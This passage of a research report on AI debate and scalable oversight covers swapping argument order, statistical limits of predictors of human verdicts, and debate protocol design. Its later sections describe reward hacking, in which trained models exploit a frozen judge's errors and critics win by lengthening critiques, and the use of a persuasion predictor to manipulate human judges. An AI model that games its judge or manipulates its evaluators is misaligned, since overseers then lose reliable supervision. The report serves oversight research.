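The slope becomes less precise. With a perfect predictor and 1,000 verdicts, the slope's standard error is about 0.32, whether the study has 20 debates with 25 judges per order or 100 debates with five. A study of this size could usually show that the slope is above zero, but not distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.5. An imperfect predictor leaves some of the true variation unexplained, so more debates help.

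Noise in the predicted gaps is more harmful because it pulls the slope towards zero. Suppose that, with unlimited runs, the gaps in a stand-in judge's vote shares would match people's exactly and have a standard deviation of 10 points. With only 20 runs per order on close debates, the slope would fall from 1 to about 0.29. With 500 runs per order, it would be about 0.91. A model can therefore seem to exaggerate order effects because the team ran it too few times.

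Researchers rarely know the true spread of the gaps, but they can estimate the ceiling from the verdicts. They randomly split each version's judges into two halves, calculate every debate's gap from each half, and find the correlation r between the two sets of gaps. The ceiling for the full panel is then √(2r / (1 + r)). With 50 judges per order and the spread assumed here, r would be about 0.33 and the ceiling 0.71, as in the table. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) has a similar problem with brain scans, because nobody saw the same item twice, and also estimates its ceiling by comparing participants.

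Dividing a predictor's correlation by the ceiling corrects for noise, but the result is unreliable when the noise is large relative to the true effects. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulated 200 interventions whose effects on two measures had a true squared correlation of 0.2. When the noise variance equalled the variance of the true effects, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.05 and the corrected one about 0.22. When the noise variance was twice as large, the corrected estimate's typical error was 0.24, which is larger than the true value of 0.2. In the debate example, the noise variance with five judges per order is ten times the true variance, so recruiting more judges is better than correcting the correlation.

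### Checks that need no verdicts

Before paying any judges, researchers can check whether a predictor's forecasts are consistent with one another. Because their AI judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions, Prasad and Nguyen relied on the rule that two opponents' chances of winning must add up to 100%.

The two sides' predicted chances of winning should also total 100% in each order of an order-swapped pair. If they don't, the predicted gaps between going first and going second can be distorted. Suppose a predictor gives A 70% and B 40% when A goes first, then gives each side 50% when B goes first. Going first raises A's predicted chance by 20 points and B's by 10, although the two gaps should be equal. The difference between the gaps always equals the difference between the totals for the two orders, here 110% and 100%. If both totals were 110%, the gaps would be equal, but the forecasts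 would still be too high.

Researchers should also swap labels such as A and B while keeping the texts in the same order, which shouldn't change the forecast for a given text. If a model adds 8 points to whichever side is labeled A, and the first speaker always has that label, the model's predicted gap will be 16 points too large. In the detective debates by Liu and colleagues, Side A always spoke first, so a model with this bias could appear to have learned the human order effect.

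The order of the answer options can also matter. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order moved a small model's simulated survey responses by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used the reversed order for half the responses to cancel out the effect. Averaging debate forecasts over labels and option orders cancels out such effects in the same way, but researchers should still report how much the separate forecasts differed.

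Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning shows roughly how large a predicted gap must be to be meaningful. If such rewording changes the gap by 15 points, a predicted gap of 10 is of little use. None of these checks can show that a predictor is good, since one that ignores order can pass them all.

### When a model's own bias looks like knowledge

Suppose people favour the first speaker by 20 points on average, and a stand-in judge favours the first text by 20 points for unrelated reasons. The stand-in would match the average human gap. If the researchers then changed the format so that people favoured the second speaker by 20 points, the stand-in might still favour the first text by 20 points and miss the human gap by 40 points.

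A match like this is weak evidence because models' own order effects differ so much. On the same order-swapped debates, Carro and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second, a 40-point gap that explains why its pooled accuracy was near 50%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging with assigned beliefs, showed no reliable order effect. If researchers try enough models, one will probably come close to the human average by luck. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that the effect of models' earlier answers on their later ones also varies between releases and system prompts, so a match may not hold after an update.

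If the gap between a model's forecasts for the two orders varies from case to case, that doesn't prove the model knows how order affects people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the effect of order on the judgments of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o varied widely with the profession in the scenario. An earlier experiment with about 600 people found no significant order effect and no significant variation between professions.

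*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that question order in a housing survey shifted the results of four models, while the human shift was close to zero. It didn't compare the models' shifts directly with the human one, so it doesn't establish that the models were more sensitive. These experiments varied the order of people or questions, not arguments, but they show why a predicted gap needs checking against real verdicts.

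Errors that depend on order can also cancel out in an average. If a model's forecast for a side is 5 points too high when that side goes first and 5 points too low when it goes second, the average error is zero, but the predicted gap between the two orders is 10 points too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the general result for studies that use model responses in place of human ones.

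When a model acts as an observer, researchers can vary the order of the texts in its prompt separately from the order in which it is told the judges read them. The forecasts for A might look like this invented example:

| | Told that judges read A first | Told that judges read B first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shows A first | 68% | 64% |
| Prompt shows B first | 50% | 46% |

In an ordinary test, the texts appear in the prompt in the same order that the judges read them, and the predicted gap is 68 − 46 = 22 points. Only 4 of those points come from telling the model which order the judges read the texts in. The other 18 come from where the texts appear in the prompt. The ordinary test can't separate these two effects, so the forecast would look very accurate if the human gap were 20 points.

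Those 18 points could still be informative, because reading the texts in order might affect the model in some of the same ways it affects people. To test this, researchers need human verdicts from at least two settings with different average gaps, or from enough debates to estimate the slope well. They can also add the gap in the model's own votes to the regression. If the observer's forecast then contributes nothing, asking the model about human judges provides no information beyond its own order effect.

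### What researchers have tested so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested forecasts of human verdicts on AI debates in which the order of the arguments was swapped. The closest studies each lack at least one part needed for such a test.

| Study | Relevant evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Human and model verdicts on the same 68 debates | A second order for each story, and forecasts of human verdicts |
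| Carro and colleagues | Human and model verdicts on debates prepared in both orders | Human results by order, and forecasts of human verdicts |
| Chen and colleagues | Model predictions of whether a reply changed someone's mind | Two competing arguments, and therefore any order to swap |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Predicted and observed effects from many experiments | AI debates |

The data from Carro and colleagues would yield at best a rough average human gap. If that average were near zero, it could rule out a stand-in with Gemma's 40-point gap, but it couldn't show whether any model can predict which debates have large gaps. Testing that would require a new experiment with stored forecasts and, if true gaps vary by about 10 points, several thousand verdicts to estimate the slope with reasonable precision.

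## Using the forecasts in a debate protocol

How a developer would use the forecasts determines whether an experiment with several thousand verdicts is worth its cost. A predictor that picks out debates for a second look can save money even if it is wrong about many of them, but one that replaces human judges has to stay accurate while the debaters adapt to it.

| Use | What the predictor has to get right | What an error costs |
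|---|---|---|
| Flag debates whose verdict probably depends on order | The ranking of debates | A wasted second panel, or a missed debate |
| Show both orders to different judges and average | Nothing, unless it chooses the debates | Twice as many panels |
| Correct a verdict collected in one order | The size and sign of each order gap | A label worse than the original |
| Replace the human verdict as a training reward | The ranking of arguments on the same question, throughout training | Debaters that learn to satisfy the predictor instead of people |

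### Flagging debates for a second panel

Argument order changes a large panel's choice when a side's average share of verdicts is less than half its order gap away from 50%. In the running example, A averages 55%, which is 5 points from 50%, and half the gap is 10 points, so the winner changes. If A averaged 70% with the same gap, it would win 80% of verdicts in one order and 60% in the other. The panel would choose A either way, so checking both orders would be unnecessary.

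Suppose the winner depends on argument order in 200 of 1,000 debates, and the developer can afford a second panel for 250. A random selection would include about 50 of the 200. A predictor that identified 120 would be well worth using, even though the other 130 debates it selected would be false alarms. Its probabilities don't need to be calibrated, because the developer uses them only to choose the 250 highest-ranked debates.

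Argument order most easily changes the verdict in close debates, so the predictor should also do better than a rule that flags the 250 closest debates and ignores order. Even a good predictor would miss 80 order-dependent debates in this example, so we can't assume that the verdict in an unflagged debate is independent of order.

### Averaging over both orders

A developer can do without a predictor by showing the two versions to different judges and averaging the results. A's vote shares of 65% and 45% average to 55%. Averaging vote shares is better than averaging winners, because one panel would choose A and the other B, which would look like a tie.

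Averaging over the two orders removes a general advantage for going first or second. If going first adds the same amount to either side's log-odds, the averaged share is above 50% exactly when A's text is stronger.

Many training runs will have only one verdict per debate. Choosing the order at random then gives A the same expected reward, 0.55. With two verdicts per debate, using each order once gives an average with a variance of 0.119, only slightly below the 0.124 from choosing the order at random each time. The better reason to pay for both orders is that the developer can see the gap between A's results in each.

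Averaging the two orders does not remove errors that are present in both. The rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested, which added 8.6 points on average, stay in the text when the sides swap places. If A's 55% includes a boost of that size, A would have received about 46% without it, and B should have won. Averaging also does not remove the effect of a falsehood that most judges already believe.

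Averaging also can't fix a debate in which one side's case suffers more from going second. Suppose A's argument needs a long technical explanation, which judges follow if they read it first but skim if they have already read B's. B's argument is short and works equally well in either position. Patient judges would give A 65% in both orders, so the 55% average understates A's case by 10 points. A general first-speaker bonus would produce the same percentages, so the verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right, but paying some judges to read more carefully might help distinguish them.

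### Correcting a verdict collected in one order

If only the version with A first exists, a developer can subtract half the predicted gap from A's share. Suppose that share is 65% and the correct figure is 55%. A predicted gap of 20 points gives the correct figure. A predicted gap of 40 points gives 45%, so the wrong side wins. A predicted gap of −20 points gives 75%, which is twice as far from the correct figure as the uncorrected 65%.

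Correcting labels with predicted gaps requires calibrated predictions. If a predictor doubles every gap, subtracting its predictions replaces each error with an equally large one in the opposite direction. Corrections improve the labels overall only if the predictor's typical error is smaller than the typical size of the true gaps. To do better than subtracting the average gap from every label, the predictor's typical error must also be smaller than the spread of the true gaps.

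The same adjustment works on single verdicts used as rewards. When A goes first, it receives 0.90 for a win and −0.10 for a loss, which averages 0.55 if it wins 65% of the time. But randomizing the order has the same effect on average without a predictor, so correction is mainly useful for old verdicts that nobody can collect again.

### Why a good test score may not survive training

In the most ambitious use, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a model of the human judge decides most training debates. A high AUC can be misleading here because training methods often compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. A predictor that only identifies questions where one side usually wins can get a high AUC across questions without giving any useful signal about which attempt was better. Researchers should therefore collect verdicts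 on several debates per question and calculate the AUC within each question.

A larger problem is that training selects for the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a debater writes 16 versions of an argument whose true persuasion probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the predictor's errors have the same standard deviation. The forecasts then correlate with the true probabilities at about 0.7, which would be a good result in a test. On average, the version with the highest forecast will have a predicted probability 12.5 points above the mean but a true probability only about 6 points above it, because half of the predicted gain is error.

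The errors stay the same size in this example. But over thousands of training steps, debaters can move to kinds of argument that weren't in the test set, where the errors could be much larger.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly this happens with small language models on school mathematics problems. The reward was a frozen judge model's estimate that a solution was right, made without seeing the correct answer. One judge had an AUC of 0.844 before training. At a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers, it accepted 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% of them later in training.

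Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't detectably improve this small model either, so the judge isn't the only reason for the lack of progress. The growing acceptance of wrong answers is the more informative result. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar failure when a model trains against its own judgments.

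Across 12 pairings of model and judge, a higher initial AUC went with less exploitation (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). But even the judge with the highest initial AUC, 0.885, went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to 47%. Wang also tried to forecast the damage to three new judges from measurements taken before training, but the result was inconclusive.

These judges were meant to recognise correct answers, whereas a persuasion predictor is meant to match people's judgments. The same mechanism should still apply, because both are fixed scoring models, and models trained against them can learn to exploit their errors.

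### Debate training with a frozen judge

An opponent who points out mistakes might make a judge harder to exploit. A team at Google DeepMind tested this on difficult competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not win.

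In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's decisions stayed in line with the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% for training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers.

The two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

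Debate alone didn't protect the judge from exploitation. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. The team thinks the players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

The researchers also weakened the judge and let the solver reply to the critic. This judge was less reliable than the standard one at the start, but its reliability declined at a similar rate, and the model's accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. If so, a developer choosing between two predictors should measure both again during training and be open to choosing the one that scored lower at first.

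The experiment can't show how training affects an order gap, because the critic always spoke after the solution. It also compared the judge's verdicts with the truth rather than with human verdicts.

### Frozen and retrained judges in image debates

An alternative to freezing the judge is to retrain it as the debaters improve. A 2026 update of Irving and colleagues' pixel game compared the two approaches. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only 4 of an image's 36 squares. Either one agent chose all 4 to support its claimed answer, or two opposing agents took turns choosing them.

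The frozen judge had learned from randomly chosen squares. As the single agent went from choosing squares at random to choosing them as effectively as possible, the share of images for which it claimed the right answer fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. With an opponent, the change ranged from a 4-point fall to a 2-point rise. When agents chose as effectively as possible, the share was therefore 5 to 23 points higher in debate than with a single agent.

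In the other condition, the judge kept training on the squares the agents were currently choosing, with the true label as its target. Debate lost its lead, and no version of it beat the single agent by a meaningful margin on any set of images tested this way. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the claimed answers, accuracy was 94.4% with one agent and at most 94.1% with two.

Much of debate's advantage with the frozen judge thus seems to have come from keeping the agents away from unusual selections that fooled it, and retraining provided similar protection. These judges were tiny classifiers that took squares as input, so the result may not carry over to judges of written arguments. The retraining also relied on true labels. A developer who has only human verdicts can retrain a predictor on them to keep its predictions close to people's verdicts as the debates change, but if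 people are wrong about the new debates, the predictor will be wrong too.

### Checking the predictor while training continues

Michael and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers train an AI judge partly on the probabilities human judges assign to answers, then keep supervising it with human judgments as the debaters improve. The number of human verdicts needed to check the forecasts depends on the type and size of error the developer wants to detect. With 200 fresh verdicts, each on a different debate, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting that forecasts for a chosen side are 10 percentage points too high on average. If half of the judges read each order, the developer can reliably detect an error in the average order gap with the same sample only if the error is at least about 20 points. Detecting a 10-point error in the gap takes roughly 800 verdicts.

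A random sample can easily miss a rare type of argument that the predictor badly overrates. Developers should also sample the debates with the highest forecasts, where training will have concentrated the errors. They should analyse this second sample separately because, if the forecasts contain noise, even a well-calibrated predictor will look too optimistic on debates chosen for their high forecasts.

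Auditing for order effects takes little compute, because the predictor only has to score each simultaneous debate in both orders. If the average predicted gap between orders grows during training, the debaters may be learning to depend on position. Choosing the reading order only after the debaters have finished writing also helps, because neither can then tailor a text to going first.

Another response is to abstain and give no reward when the predicted winner differs between the two orders. This can discard much of the data. The strictest confidence filter that Carro and colleagues applied removed almost three-quarters of the human verdicts. Discarding unclear debates also leaves the hardest questions without supervision. If an abstention counts as half a win, a side with a 30% chance of winning also has an incentive to make the debate unclear.

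### Using several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of human judges do better than individuals. They combined the judges' verdicts either by simple majority or by giving more weight to confident judges.

| Method | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Most of the 20-point rise came from reading the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading it, so a simple majority vote added about 1 point and the weighted vote about 4. Letting people discuss the debate first didn't help. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Larger panels of language models didn't reliably help either. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.8% accuracy and voting among seven gave 56.3%, a difference that could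 be due to chance.

Voting reduces the effect of judges' independent errors but amplifies the errors they share, including order effects. In the running example, a panel of seven independent judges would choose A 80% of the time if they all read A first and 39% of the time if they all read it second. The order gap is 20 points for a single judge and 41 points for the panel. If each judge gets a random order instead, the panel would choose A 61% of the time, regardless of which side the developer lists first. A developer who adds judges should therefore vary the order within each panel.

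### Protocols that tolerate some human error

No panel or predictor will remove every human error, so some theorists study how much error a protocol can withstand. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues limits both how often people are wrong and how often the simulated judge differs from them, and these two limits add up. If people are wrong on at most 5% of questions and the simulation differs from them on at most 3%, the simulated judge could be wrong on as many as 8%. Tests of a persuasion predictor provide evidence only about how often the simulation differs from people.

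The debate protocol in Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is designed to tolerate a small fraction of wrong human answers. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues against it. Bob first fixes a rule for rejecting human answers, and he may replace any answer the rule covers with his own. The rule can cover at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, such as 1%. Alice then wins only if her argument survives whichever 1% of answers Bob chooses to overturn. If people are wrong on no more than 1% of questions, Alice can't use their mistakes to win with a false claim, because Bob can reject all of them.

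In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human's. Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy in which an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop replaces the human. Alice needs only a few of the oracle's answers to settle the question for one program. Because they cover a tiny fraction of all possible questions, Bob can overturn every one of them, and Alice loses even when she is right.

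Irving gives two ways to set ε. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with more time, and compare these with ordinary judges' answers to estimate how often the judges are wrong. They also need to know which distribution of questions to measure, which Irving concedes is hard. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly, though Irving admits that this "isn't amazing".

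The second option gives the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate, but no evidence that people's error rates stay below it. The reply also doesn't address the halting analogy, which remains a serious objection for any question whose answer depends on a narrow set of facts.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, called for a much richer theory of human error, because people make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. A predictor of order gaps could supply a small part of that theory. Suppose people are wrong on 6% of questions, and a developer can trace two-thirds of those errors to debates whose outcome depends on argument order. If the developer handled those debates separately, ε would need to cover only the remaining 2%, provided the predictor still works on trained debaters.

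### Whether small changes have large effects

Errors can build up in protocols that break a claim into parts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one such protocol in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* to stop debaters from winning with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. One debater divides a claim into subclaims, and the other assigns them probabilities. Buhl and colleagues explain that the protocol needs stability, meaning that slightly different probabilities shouldn't change the final outcome.

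This could fail because order effects can compound across subclaims. In an invented example, a conclusion depends on five subclaims, and a separate judge has to accept each one. If each judge accepts with 95% probability in one order and 85% in the other, all five accept 77% of the time in the first order and 44% in the second, so a 10-point gap for each subclaim becomes a 33-point gap for the conclusion.

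Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support the stability assumption, so they left that part of their safety case blank. Their protocol doesn't answer questions that fail the assumption, so instability makes the system less useful but doesn't make it output falsehoods. If most of the important questions were unstable, though, developers would have little reason to use it.

In its agenda on cognitive science, the UK AI Security Institute says it knew of no earlier work on how small changes affect human judges. Swapping the order of arguments in debates would be a natural first experiment, but researchers would still have to test how such changes combine across many steps.

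### Detecting manipulation or producing it

A predictor that finds debates decided by presentation could also help someone write them. Anyone with access to it can generate many drafts and keep the one with the highest predicted chance of persuading the judge, whether or not its claims are true. Some proposals deliberately combine these two uses. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* suggests building human cognitive biases into adversarial training, so that one debater learns to expose weaknesses a human judge would miss.

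One reply is that detecting order effects requires a less accurate predictor than manipulating judges does. A developer needs only a rough ranking of finished debates and can check the flagged ones with human judges. A manipulator has to rank drafts of the same argument and rely on the forecasts for the drafts it selects, which selection makes the least accurate. Debaters rewarded by human verdicts will also learn what persuades people even if nobody builds a predictor.

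This reply is convincing for a tool that only estimates order gaps, because a debater can't exploit position if the developer chooses it at random. It is much weaker for an accurate general predictor of persuasion, which would let debaters easily test drafts without recruiting anyone. Developers could reduce the risk by publishing average order gaps while restricting access to the predictor. They should also keep a second predictor that never supplies rewards and use it to look for manipulation, since training against the first could make that one unreliable.
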